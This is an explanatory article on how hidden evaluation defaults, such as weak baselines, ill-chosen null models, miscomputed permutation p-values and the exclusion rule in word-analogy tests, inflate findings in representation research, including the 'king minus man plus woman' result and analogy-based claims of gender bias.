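# How hidden evaluation choices inflate striking findings in representation research

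## What a claim about a model's internals rests on

A neural network turns each input, such as a word, a sentence or an image, into lists of numbers, and transforms those lists layer by layer until it produces an output. Representation research studies the information these intermediate lists hold, their geometry, and how closely they resemble the lists inside other networks or the activity of brains. It is a branch of interpretability, which tries to explain why trained networks behave as they do. The lists need study because no one designs them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify the learning procedure, and training determines what the model learns.

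Findings in the field are often short claims backed by a number. "Layer 6 of the model represents tense" might rest on a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time. That score depends on a series of small decisions, many of them software defaults or habits of the field. A hidden evaluation choice is a default that changes the result but is not apparent from the reported claim. It can inflate a score, meaning that part of the score would remain if the claimed property were absent, or would vanish under an equally defensible choice. The field's most famous demonstration, the word arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen", depends on one such choice, a rule about which answers the solver may return.

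### Representations and how researchers read them

A representation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for an input. Researchers also call the representation of a single word an embedding. A toy model with three numbers per word might give "cat" the representation (1, 0, 3) and "tax" the representation (0, 1, 3). Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are by the angle between them. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. For "cat" and "tax" the products add up to 9 and each vector has length √10, so the similarity is 9/10, or 0.9. If every word in the toy model has a 3 in the last place, the two words look nearly identical only because of an entry that carries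 no information about cats or taxes. Without that entry, their similarity is 0.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a representation. In the toy model, a probe for "is an animal" could subtract the second number from the first and answer yes when the result is above zero, as it is for "cat" (1) but not for "tax" (−1). The probe learns this rule from labelled words and is tested on words kept out of training. High accuracy means that the property is decodable, meaning a classifier can recover it from the vector, but the network may never use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, notes that early work largely assumed that networks use the properties probes find.

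A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rebuilds a representation from a few active units out of a very large set. Its encoder converts the representation h into a much longer list z that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. In the standard version, which Barez and colleagues set out, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z:

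‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

An SAE's units are called latents, and the constant λ sets how strongly the penalty favours having few of them active. If each representation has 512 numbers and the SAE has eight times as many latents, it has 4,096, of which perhaps 30 are active on a given word. If one latent is active on "Paris", "Ohio" and "Kyoto", a researcher may present it as the model's feature for place names. The SAE supplies only the latent's activity and a direction in the vector space. A person or a language model chooses the name after looking at examples.

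### From vector to published claim

To get from a representation to a claim, researchers choose inputs, read something out, score it, compare the score, and pick what to show. For example, a hypothetical team might want to know whether a twelve-layer language model represents tense.

| Step | What the team did | An equally defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs | 1,000 sentences, 700 of them in the present tense and 300 in the past | 500 in each tense |
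| Read something out | A linear probe on the vector at each sentence's last word | The same probe on the average over all words |
| Score it | Accuracy on 500 sentences kept out of training: 90% | The average of the accuracies for the two tenses: 85% |
| Compare the score | Coin-flipping: 50% | Always answering "present": 70%. A probe on the word vectors that enter the model: 88% |
| Pick what to show | Layer 6, the best of the twelve | All twelve layers, or one named in advance |

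The two figures in the scoring row come from the same predictions. The test set has 350 present-tense and 150 past-tense sentences, and the probe gets 340 and 110 of them right, respectively. Its accuracy over all 500 sentences is 90 per cent. Its accuracy is 97 per cent on the present tense and 73 per cent on the past tense, which average to 85 per cent.

A probe's score matters less than what it is compared with. The tense probe gains 40 points over coin-flipping, 20 over always answering "present", and 2 over a probe on the vectors that the model started from. Belinkov illustrates the problem by asking whether a score of 87.8, given alone, is high or low. He also writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probe's training data. Someone who claims that "layer 6 represents tense" specifies only the model and leaves out the other three.

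### The argument behind the claim

Most such claims rest on the same short argument:

1. The score is high.
2. If the property were absent, the score would be low.
3. So the property is present.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion holds if its premises do. The two premises have a probabilistic form in the philosophy of science. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) holds that data are evidence for a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the hypothesis would very probably have passed the test less well if it were false. Mayo calls the second condition severity. It concerns how thoroughly a test has probed for error, not how probable the hypothesis is.

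When an evaluation choice is hidden, the first premise is usually still true. The team's probe does reach 90 per cent, and rerunning the code will give the same score, so reproducing the result does not expose the problem. The premise that fails is that the score would be low without the property. A probe that ignored its input and always answered "present" would score 70 per cent, and two unrelated words in the toy model have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Selection has the same effect. If a meaningless latent has a 1 per cent chance of looking meaningful on a quick inspection, an SAE with 4,096 meaningless latents will still have about 41 that a paper could present as meaningful.

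A description of a system can pass a test even when it retains no information about that system. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from the modelling of physical systems, where researchers accept a simplified description if its current value predicts its future values. A description that maps every state of the system to zero passes this test perfectly, because its future values are also zero.

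A weak second premise can remove most of a score's value as evidence. Suppose a score of 90 or more turns up in 90 per cent of studies where the property is present and in 5 per cent of those where it is absent. Such a score is 18 times as likely with the property as without it, so a reader who began at even odds should end up about 95 per cent sure that the property is present. If some evaluation default raises the 5 per cent to 80 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.125, and the same score should leave that reader only about 53 per cent sure.

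That calculation uses a ratio of likelihoods, which Mayo considers inadequate on its own as a measure of evidence. Mayo thinks it matters whether a researcher named a hypothesis in advance or built it to fit the data, because a search can turn up a well-fitting hypothesis when there is nothing to find. On the likelihood view, this makes no difference. Mayo also warns against comparing a hypothesis with only one weak rival. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", but it hardly supports "90 per cent of swans are white", since so many other percentages remain possible. Similarly, a probe that beats coin-flipping has beaten a rival that few people believed in.

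### Errors, fraud and noise

A hidden evaluation choice differs from a coding error in that it works as its author intended, and a competent colleague might defend it. Scoring by plain accuracy, for example, is reasonable. A coding error makes the program do something its author did not intend, and once the author finds it, there is no case for keeping it.

Researchers can make hidden choices without intending to deceive anyone. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued this for statistics in general in American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014). Their "garden of forking paths" describes a researcher who honestly runs one analysis but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. The result can be as unreliable as if the researcher had tried every analysis and kept the best. Some hidden choices in representation research are of this kind, such as choosing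 layer 6 after seeing the results for all twelve layers. Others, such as a software package's defaults, were set before anyone saw the data. Writing such a default into a plan beforehand would not lower the score it produces when the property is absent.

Sampling noise shrinks with more data. An accuracy of 90 per cent has a standard error of 3 points on 100 sentences and 0.3 points on 10,000. Always answering "present" scores about 70 per cent on either sample, as long as the mix of tenses stays the same. More data therefore make an inflated score more precise but no less inflated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly distinguishes estimation error, which covers variation across random seeds and datasets, from a mismatch between the quantity a researcher measures and the one the claim is about. Its example of a mismatch is a paper that shows a concept is linearly decodable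 but reports that the network computes it.

### Baselines and null models

Baselines and null models help researchers check whether a score would have been low without the property. A baseline is a simpler method scored on the same task, such as always answering "present" or using a probe on the incoming word vectors. It shows how much of a result needs no special explanation. A null model is a system or dataset that a researcher builds to lack the property and then measures with the same procedure as the real one.

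A high score means different things for a baseline and a null model. A baseline may well have the property. If the word vectors reach 88 per cent, this is probably because endings such as "-ed" reveal tense, and the right conclusion is that layer 6 adds little to what the model received. A null model is built to lack the property, so if it scores 88 per cent, the measurement is at fault. A baseline can also use any method and often yields a single score, whereas a null model has to go through every step that the real model went through. Researchers can usually draw many versions of a null model, which gives them a range of scores to compare with the real model's.

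Whether something counts as a null model depends on the claim. A network with the same architecture and random weights is untrained, so it is a suitable null for "training put tense into layer 6". It is not a suitable null for "tense is decodable from layer 6", because random layers can preserve much of the information in a sentence. Many papers call this network a "random baseline", which obscures the difference. Shuffling the labels, so that each sentence gets the tense of some other sentence, makes a null for the claim that vectors and labels are associated. Rotating all the vectors at random changes the values of individual units but leaves every angle unchanged, so it can test a claim about individual units but not one about cosine similarity.

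A null can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026), on networks that solve physical equations, avoids shuffling for this reason. The quantities it studies vary smoothly across space, and shuffling destroys that smoothness, so any smooth quantity would beat the null whether or not training had anything to do with it. A good null keeps everything except the property being tested. Even then, beating it rules out only the explanation that the null represents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* adds that a candidate can beat every null and still lack the meaning its discoverers give it. Establishing that meaning requires a separate test of something it would imply. For the place-name latent, one such test would be whether switching it off makes the model worse at predicting place names in particular.

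### A p-value from null draws

With several versions of a null model, a researcher can say how unusual the real score is. Let B be the number of null draws. The permutation p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed one) / (B + 1)

Suppose the team builds 20 copies of its model with random weights, and the copies score between 81 and 89 per cent. None reaches the observed 90, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy had reached 90, p would be 2/21, about 0.095, and with two it would be 3/21, about 0.143. With 20 copies, p cannot go below 0.048, however high the observed score. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 copies.

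If the trained model were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to hold any of the 21 places in the ranking, so its chance of coming first would be 1/21. The formula adds 1 to count the trained model as a member of that group. Leaving out the 1 gives 0/20, a p-value of zero, which would mean that 20 random models were enough to rule out chance entirely. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate how much this omission raises the false positive rate. A researcher who divides by 20 and accepts any p-value up to 0.05 will accept both first and second place, and so will be wrong in 2 of every 21 cases where there is no real difference, almost double the intended rate.

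The p-value depends only on how the real score ranks against the null scores. The team's null scores fall between 81 and 89 per cent, which gives a p-value of 0.048. Null scores between 48 and 55 per cent would give the same p-value, although the effect would be large instead of very small. A paper should therefore report the gap between the real score and the null scores as well as the p-value. Running many tests creates a further problem, because some will pass by chance. If a researcher ran the test on each of 4,096 meaningless latents with 20 draws apiece, about 195 would get a p-value of 0.048. A standard correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, would require at least 81,919 draws per latent before any of them could pass.

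The ranking argument also assumes that the real model and the null models were treated the same way, and the invented team broke that assumption. It reported the best of twelve layers for the trained model. If it took only layer 6 from each random copy, the trained model had twelve times as many chances to rank first as any one copy. If the layers' scores were independent, a trained model no better than the copies would rank first in 12 cases out of 32, a probability of 0.375 rather than 0.048. Real layers resemble one another, so the probability would be lower than 0.375 but still above 0.048. Taking the best of twelve layers from every random copy as well would make the treatment equal.

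## Word analogies and the rule that excludes the question's own words

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that they could solve analogies by adding and subtracting word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. They started from the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman", and found that the nearest word was "queen". The difference between two word vectors, such as woman minus man, is called an offset. If the same offset leads from "king" to "queen", from "uncle" to "aunt" and from "actor" to "actress", the embeddings seem to store the relation between male and female words as a direction. The finding was surprising because word2vec, the program that made the embeddings, learns only which words tend to occur near one another.

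### The analogy formula

An analogy question consists of a pair of related words, a and a*, and a third word, b. The solver has to find b*, the word that is to b as a* is to a. It adds the offset a* − a to b. The result almost never coincides with a word's vector, so the solver returns the word with the highest cosine similarity to it:

answer = argmax cos(w, b + a* − a), over all words w in the vocabulary

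Here "argmax" means the word w that gives the highest value. Most studies use a slightly different formula:

answer = argmax cos(w, b + a* − a), over all words w except a, a* and b

As an added condition, the exclusion rule bars the solver from returning any of the question's own words. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", it cannot return "man", "woman" or "king".

Mikolov and colleagues did mention the rule. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that it is also the default in the word2vec code and in Gensim, a popular software library for word embeddings. Nissim and colleagues believed that few people in the field knew about the rule and even fewer outside it, and the response to a first version of their paper confirmed this. People repeat the claim that king − man + woman gives queen without mentioning the rule.

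Researchers usually score embeddings on the Google analogy test set, which Mikolov and colleagues published. It has 19,544 questions in 14 categories, some about grammar ("banana" to "bananas") and some about the world ("Athens" to "Greece"). One category of capital cities has 4,524 questions, while the category for male and female words has only 506, less than 3 per cent of the total.

### A worked example

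Suppose a vocabulary has five words, each represented by three numbers. The target for "man is to king as woman is to what?" is king − man + woman, or (4, 0, 5) − (4, 0, 1) + (4, 1, 1) = (4, 1, 5).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with the target (4, 1, 5) | Cosine with "king" |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (4, 0, 5) | 0.988 | 1 |
| queen | (3, 3, 5) | 0.941 | 0.881 |
| prince | (5, 0, 3) | 0.926 | 0.937 |
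| woman | (4, 1, 1) | 0.800 | 0.773 |
| man | (4, 0, 1) | 0.786 | 0.795 |

The word nearest to the target is "king", because the offset from "man" to "woman" is only (0, 1, 0) and adding it to "king" barely changes the vector. The solver returns "queen" only when the rule excludes "king".

The offset still affected the answer. Without it, a solver that starts at "king" and may not return "king" would choose "prince", which scores 0.937 against 0.881 for "queen". Adding the offset moves the starting point closer to "queen" and farther from "prince", which reverses their order. The correct answer thus depends on both the rule and the offset, and someone who sees only the answer cannot tell how much each contributed.

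In this example, the offset (0, 1, 0) points in nearly the right direction but is too short. The step from "king" to "queen" is (−1, 3, 0), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the offset but is more than three times as long. If "woman" were at (4, 3, 1), the target would be (4, 3, 5), and "queen" would be closer to it than "king" even without the exclusion rule, with a cosine of 0.992 against 0.906. Real embeddings fail for a different reason.

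### Solving analogies without the offset

In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) tested how much of a real score comes from the offset, using the Google set and three sets of word2vec embeddings. The embeddings differed mainly in how many words on each side (two, five or ten) counted as a word's context during training.

Linzen first ran the formula without the exclusion rule. The solver returned b in 93 per cent of cases and a* in 5 per cent. All other words, including the correct answers, made up the remaining 2 per cent. For example, given "debug" is to "debugging" as "scream" is to a missing word, the solver would typically return "scream" instead of "screaming".

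With the rule back in place, Linzen compared the usual method with three baselines that use the offset wrongly or not at all. The last column gives each method's answer in the five-word example above.

| Method | The solver returns the permitted word nearest to | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | b + a* − a | queen |
| ONLY-B | b | prince |
| IGNORE-A | a* + b | prince |
| ADD-OPPOSITE | b − (a* − a) | prince |

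ONLY-B does not use the example pair, yet it answered 70 per cent of the plural questions correctly, because the nearest neighbour of a singular noun is usually its plural. ADD-OPPOSITE moves from b in the direction opposite to the offset, and it still got 45 per cent of the plurals right. A high score on plurals is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings store "plural" as an offset. It may only mean that "banana" and "bananas" are close together, so a solver barred from returning one tends to return the other.

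The baselines did much worse elsewhere, for instance on questions that go from an adjective to its superlative. IGNORE-A beat ONLY-B in 10 of the 14 categories, perhaps because a* is an example of the right kind of answer. Adding "Greece" to "Baghdad", for example, favours countries over cities. The usual method beat every baseline in every category, but the margins varied widely, and its accuracy ranged from 13 to 90 per cent. Linzen's overall results are below, with the baselines' scores calculated from the margins.

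| Context on each side | Usual method | IGNORE-A | ONLY-B | Margin over IGNORE-A | Margin over ONLY-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% | 41 points | 42 points |
| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% | 29 points | 36 points |
| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% | 26 points | 33 points |

The embeddings with a two-word context have the lowest accuracy but the largest margins, so they give the best evidence of consistent offsets. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would prefer the five-word context.

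The margins measure the offset's contribution only approximately, because these methods are baselines and not null models. A solver that added a meaningless offset would move away from b, and could score lower than one that stayed there. On plurals, moving in the wrong direction scored 25 points lower than staying at b. The margin over ONLY-B may therefore understate the difference between a good offset and a useless one.

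Linzen also ran the questions backwards, so that "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" became "debugging is to debug as screaming is to what?" The reversed offset has the same length and lies along the same line, so accuracy should have stayed the same if the test measured only whether offsets are consistent. Instead, it fell by 11 points on average. The drop from 69 to 17 per cent on American cities and states can be explained by the fact that a state has many cities and the question accepts only one. But accuracy also fell from 90 to 53 per cent on common capitals, where each country has only one capital. Across categories, the change in the usual method's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change in ONLY-B's. Much of the difference between the two directions therefore seems to come from how crowded each word's neighbourhood is.

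*On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022) makes a similar comparison for 400,000 English words, using embeddings from GloVe, another program that learns from which words occur together. It compares guesses based on one question word with guesses based on all three, and concludes that the analogy matters less than the usual accuracies suggest. In one case, adding the offset doubled the average number of words to search through.

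### Accuracy with and without the rule

Other researchers measured the cost of lifting the rule on embeddings that anyone could download. Nissim and colleagues modified the standard code to permit the question's words and ran it on word2vec embeddings trained on Google News. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, did the same for GloVe embeddings of three sizes. Their accuracies on the Google set were:

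| Study | Embeddings and method | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissim and colleagues | word2vec, usual method | 74% | 21% |
| Nissim and colleagues | word2vec, 3CosMul | 75% | 47% |
| Schluter | GloVe, 50 numbers per word | 46% | 30% |
| Schluter | GloVe, 100 numbers per word | 63% | 33% |
| Schluter | GloVe, 300 numbers per word | 72% | 19% |

Removing the rule lowers accuracy by 16 to 53 points, so no single correction can convert published accuracies into unrestricted ones. GloVe embeddings improve with size under the rule, but the largest perform worst without it. Schluter saw the same reversal on a second test set of 8,000 grammatical questions, where the largest embeddings' accuracy fell from 62 to 12 per cent. When the solver returned a word from the question, that word was the correct answer's partner 99 per cent of the time, for example "king" instead of "queen".

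3CosMul is a variant that Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proposed in 2014, and its smaller loss has a simple explanation. When all word vectors have length 1, the usual formula ranks each candidate w by a sum of three similarities:

cos(w, b) + cos(w, a*) − cos(w, a)

The word b has a perfect similarity of 1 with itself, and this large term can outweigh the other two. 3CosMul multiplies and divides instead:

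cos(w, b) × cos(w, a*) / cos(w, a)

This makes it harder for one large term to dominate. In the five-word example, "king" scores 0.97 and "queen" scores 1.01, so 3CosMul returns "queen" without the exclusion rule. On the real test set, 3CosMul still lost 28 points when Nissim and colleagues removed the rule.

Most evaluation code also rescales every word vector to length 1 before testing, a second default that Schluter found to have a large effect. With the exclusion rule on, skipping this step lowered accuracy from 46 to 21 per cent for the smallest GloVe embeddings and from 72 to 65 per cent for the largest.

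### The case for the rule

The exclusion rule has a reasonable defence. Analogies traditionally have four different terms, and so do the questions in the Google set. A person who hears "man is to woman as king is to what?" would not consider answering "king", so it seems unfair to let the solver give that answer.

Linzen accepts that people would also rule out the question's words, but objects that when a programmer builds this knowledge into the solver, its success no longer shows how the embeddings are organised. This objection seems right. The rule is sensible in a program meant to solve analogies, but it can discard wrong answers that would count as evidence against the claim that a consistent offset leads from male words to female words.

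Nor do analogies always have four different terms. Nissim and colleagues list several exceptions:

- "Cat is to animal as dog is to animal" repeats its second term.
- "Silver is to gold as bronze is to silver" repeats its first.
- The past tense of "split" is "split", and the capital of Singapore is Singapore.

Excluding the question's own words makes the correct answer unreachable when it is one of those words. For example, the query "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" cannot return "doctor", yet results from queries like this, such as "nurse", became well-known evidence of social bias.

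Removing the rule does not produce a fair test either, because the unrestricted solver faces a very high bar. Suppose all word vectors have length 1, and write o for the example pair's offset, a* − a, and p for the offset the solver needs, b* − b. The solver prefers b* to b only if the target b + o is closer to b*:

(b + o) · b* > (b + o) · b

Moving everything to one side gives (b + o) · p > 0, or o · p > −b · p. Because b has length 1, the right-hand side equals 1 − cos(b, b*), which is half the squared length of p. If o and p are equally long, dividing both sides by the squared length leaves

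cos(o, p) > 1/2

The solver can therefore move off the word it started from only if the two offsets lie within 60 degrees of each other, which means a cosine of at least 0.5. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, with cosines close to 0. A cosine of 0.4 between the offsets of every pair of male and female words would be a striking regularity, but the unrestricted solver would still answer "king". An accuracy of 21 per cent therefore understates the regularity in the embeddings, and 74 per cent overstates it.

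### Measuring the offsets directly

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing offsets with one another instead of searching for words. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) did this for the Google News embeddings in *Analogies minus analogy test*. They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The relations are inflectional (such as singular and plural), derivational (which form one word from another), encyclopedic (such as countries and capitals) or lexicographic (such as synonyms and antonyms).

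The average cosine between two offsets of the same relation was about 0.3 for inflectional relations and lower for the rest. All four averages are well below 0.5, which is consistent with the solver usually failing to leave b. Fournier and colleagues also found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, and that offsets within a relation have similar lengths. They therefore reject Schluter's suggestion that real offsets are too short because the words of a pair are so close that they cancel out. Unlike the offset in the five-word example, real offsets are long enough but point in different directions.

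Offsets between word pairs can have a positive average cosine even if the embeddings do not encode the relation between the words. Suppose all country names lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another. Every offset from a country to a capital then points roughly from the first region to the second, including the offset from France to Beijing. To show that the embeddings encode "capital of", a researcher must find that the offsets from France to Paris and from China to Beijing are more alike than those from France to Beijing and from China to Paris.

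Fournier and colleagues therefore built a null model by shuffling the second words within each relation, which keeps the words and their regions the same but breaks the pairing. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two randomly picked true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means true offsets are no more parallel than shuffled ones, and 1 means they are always more parallel. The table gives the scores for the Google News embeddings, along with the accuracy of the usual solver.

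| Relation type | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 68.6% | 9.9% |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 6.3% | 0.6% |

Inflectional relations pass clearly, with true offsets much more parallel than shuffled ones, even though the unrestricted solver gets only a tenth of the questions right. For encyclopedic relations, shuffling removes little of the parallelism, so most of it comes from the separation between groups of words rather than from correct pairing. Pairing words from different encyclopedic relations at random gave an even higher average cosine, 0.26. The pairing consistency of 0.559 is above chance, but it supports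 a much weaker claim than "the embeddings encode which capital belongs to which country".

Accuracy on encyclopedic analogies also rises slightly without the rule. A likely reason is that BATS includes relations such as country and language, where two countries can share an answer. The correct answer then already appears in the question, so the rule would forbid it.

The choice of measure also affects which embeddings look best. On inflectional relations, word2vec scores 69 per cent on the usual test, while ConceptNet Numberbatch, which adds information from a database of general knowledge, scores 36 per cent. On pairing consistency, Numberbatch scores higher, with 0.924 to word2vec's 0.851.

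Plots of analogies can also mislead when the words form tight clusters. Papers often plot word vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and then draw roughly parallel lines between the words in each pair. Schluter notes that if a researcher projects only two groups of words and each group is tightly clustered, the lines between them will look parallel anyway. Mismatched pairs, such as France and Beijing, would produce much the same picture.

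### Why offsets arise at all

Some regularity remains after these controls, and most theories of it begin with how often words occur together. For a word i and a context word c, let M(i, c) be the ratio of how often they occur together to how often they would by chance. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose that each word is a set of attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and that each attribute multiplies M by an independent factor.

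Taking logarithms turns these factors into sums. For some context word, say "throne", let r and n be the contributions of being royal and not royal, and m and f those of being male and female. The PMI of "throne" with each word is then:

- king: r + m
- man: n + m
- woman: n + f
- queen: r + f

King − man + woman gives (r + m) − (n + m) + (n + f), which is r + f, the value for "queen". The same terms cancel for every context word, so the analogy holds for the whole list of PMI values. Korchinski and colleagues prove that it also holds for embeddings that compress these lists, however strong each attribute is, as long as the embedding has enough dimensions. If embeddings are built from M itself, the factors multiply and do not cancel in general. Consistent with this, they found that embeddings of Wikipedia text solved more analogies when based on the logarithm.

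The model also explains why analogies survive when researchers remove every co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". In the model, an offset comes from how each word co-occurs with the whole vocabulary, so removing a few pairs hardly changes it. Simulated analogies also remained accurate after Korchinski and colleagues added noise and deleted 85 per cent of the words.

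Earlier theories often assumed that the ratio of a context word's probability near "king" to its probability near "queen" equals the corresponding ratio for "man" and "woman". This assumption leads to the same cancellation but doesn't explain why the ratios should match. Some theorists also assumed that meanings are spread evenly in all directions of a hidden space. Korchinski and colleagues object that PMI values would then vary equally along each of their main directions, whereas in real text they vary far more along some directions than others. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) rejects another explanation, which treats analogies as a kind of paraphrase, but accepts that word vectors encode real regularities.

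In the exact version of the attribute model, the exclusion rule would make no difference, because king − man + woman gives exactly the vector for "queen". Offsets of the same relation are also parallel, with a cosine of 1. Fournier and colleagues found real average cosines between 0.03 and 0.3. The model therefore gives a good reason why offsets should share a component, but not why that component is so small. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several meanings, such as "bank", are one complication.

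### Vector arithmetic beyond single words

Researchers have since applied the same arithmetic to whole sentences and to the internal layers of language models, and have handled the question's own items in different ways. In *Sentence Analogies*, Zhu and de Melo (2020) give the formula with the exclusion rule and extend the method to sentence embeddings. Many of their sentences come from templates, which produce pairs such as "I've never been to Amman" and "I've never been to Jordan". Sentences that differ by one word are likely to have similar vectors, so the rule may matter at least as much for sentences as for single words.

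In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested word analogies in Llama-2-7b, a language model from Meta, such as whether Athens − Greece + China leads to Beijing. With the model's raw vectors, the nearest word was correct 47 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 80 per cent when they first passed the vectors through the combined weights of 80 attention heads chosen because they copy word meanings. Attention heads are the parts of the model that move information between words. Feucht and colleagues appear to have allowed the question's own words as answers, since they report that wrong answers on some grammatical tasks were often one of those words.

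They did, however, limit the solver to a list of words that appear in the task, so a question about capitals could not produce "Shanghai" unless Shanghai was on the list. This makes 80 per cent hard to compare with an accuracy over a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words. The improvement from 47 to 80 per cent still stands because both figures use the same list, and the study also plots the accuracy of random guessing.

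Lee and Vijayan (2026) tested vector algebra in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* without searching for a nearest word, so the exclusion rule does not arise. They gave six language models prompts with five worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. They then tested whether the vector for each answer was a weighted sum of the vectors for the question word and the separator before the answer, taking one direction at a time for 30 main directions in each layer. In the best three cases for each model and task, the sum explained between 65 and 99 per cent of the variation in the answers. With shuffled answers, the best three explained at most 2 per cent. The comparison is fair because it uses the best three in both conditions, but the claim is looser than the one about "king" and "queen". The weights are fitted to the data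 separately for each direction, whereas the classic formula fixes them at plus one and minus one and must work for the whole vector.

The clearest success without the rule is in Zhang and McCoy's *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026). Because of Linzen's criticism, they kept the question's items among the possible answers. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols, then formed analogies by swapping symbols in matching positions. The correct sequence ranked first 99.2 per cent of the time.

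Zhang and McCoy also tested ModernBERT, a model that produces sentence embeddings, on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". When they changed only the subject, the offsets for matching changes had an average cosine of 0.89. This is far above the 0.5 that an unrestricted solver needs and about three times the highest average for the word relations in BATS. Their materials are unusually favourable to offsets because every sequence and sentence fits a fixed template with interchangeable parts. Natural vocabulary is less regular; for example, "queen" differs from "king" in more ways than "woman" differs from "man".

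## Analogies offered as proof of social bias

The best-known evidence that word embeddings absorb prejudice from text is an analogy. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues applied the arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen" to the Google News embeddings, and got the analogy in their title. They also reported the analogy "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse". They worried that software built on embeddings would pass such associations on, for example by ranking John's web page above Mary's in a search for computer scientists. Similar examples spread widely, and in 2019 the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed some in the opening speech of its annual conference.

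The exclusion rule bars "doctor" as an answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" Even an embedding with no gender bias would therefore produce some other word, so the absence of "doctor" is not evidence of bias.

### The famous queries without the rule

Nissim and colleagues ran three well-known queries on the Google News embeddings with and without the rule. The usual method and 3CosMul gave the same answers:

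| Query | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to | homemaker | computer programmer |

People usually quote the first query with the answer "nurse", but even with the rule it returns "gynecologist", a kind of doctor. "Nurse" comes first only when "he" and "she" replace "man" and "woman".

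The last column is weak evidence too. In the first version of their paper, Nissim and colleagues said that the data do not support some of the most widely used biased analogies. But the unrestricted solver also answers "king" when asked for the female counterpart of a king, which does not show that the embeddings treat "king" and "queen" alike.

Some numbers show how high the bar is here. Let a word's gender score be g(w) = cos(w, woman) − cos(w, man). Because "computer programmer" is perfectly similar to itself, another word w can beat it only if

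g(w) − g(computer programmer) > 1 − cos(w, computer programmer)

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) report in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* that the cosine between "homemaker" and "computer programmer" is 0.50. To be returned instead of "computer programmer", "homemaker" would therefore need a gender score more than 0.50 higher. Zhang and colleagues also computed gender scores for 48,088 common words, using ten gender pairs, and found a standard deviation of 0.053, so the gap would have to exceed nine standard deviations. A heavily biased embedding could easily have a smaller gap and still return "computer programmer".

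### Choosing the query

Someone has to pick the words in an analogy question and the order they go in. People usually ask what a woman is if a man is a doctor, and seldom the reverse. With every word permitted, the ten highest-ranked answers to each question were:

- **Man is to doctor as woman is to:** doctor, gynecologist, nurse, doctors, physician, pediatrician, nurse practitioner, obstetrician, ob-gyn, midwife.
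- **Woman is to doctor as man is to:** doctor, physician, doctors, surgeon, dentist, cardiologist, neurologist, neurosurgeon, urologist, Doctor.

These lists are more informative than any single answer. Both searches start from "doctor" and move the same distance in opposite directions, so the difference between the lists must come from the direction. "Nurse" and "midwife" appear only in the list for women, and "surgeon" only in the list for men. This looks like a stereotype, but part of the difference may reflect the gender of patients, since gynecologists and obstetricians treat women whatever their own gender. When Nissim and colleagues asked what a dog is if a man is a doctor, the answer was "veterinarian", a word associated with dogs because they are the patients.

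Zhang and colleagues give a less striking explanation for "homemaker". "Man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words, so swapping one for the other moves the target only slightly. The answer will then be a close neighbour of the starting word, however the two words are related. For example, "man is to apple as woman is to what?" gives "apples". Zhang and colleagues tested 550 word pairs unrelated to gender in the same analogy, and the solver returned the second word of the pair 22 per cent of the time overall and 76 per cent of the time for singular-plural pairs.

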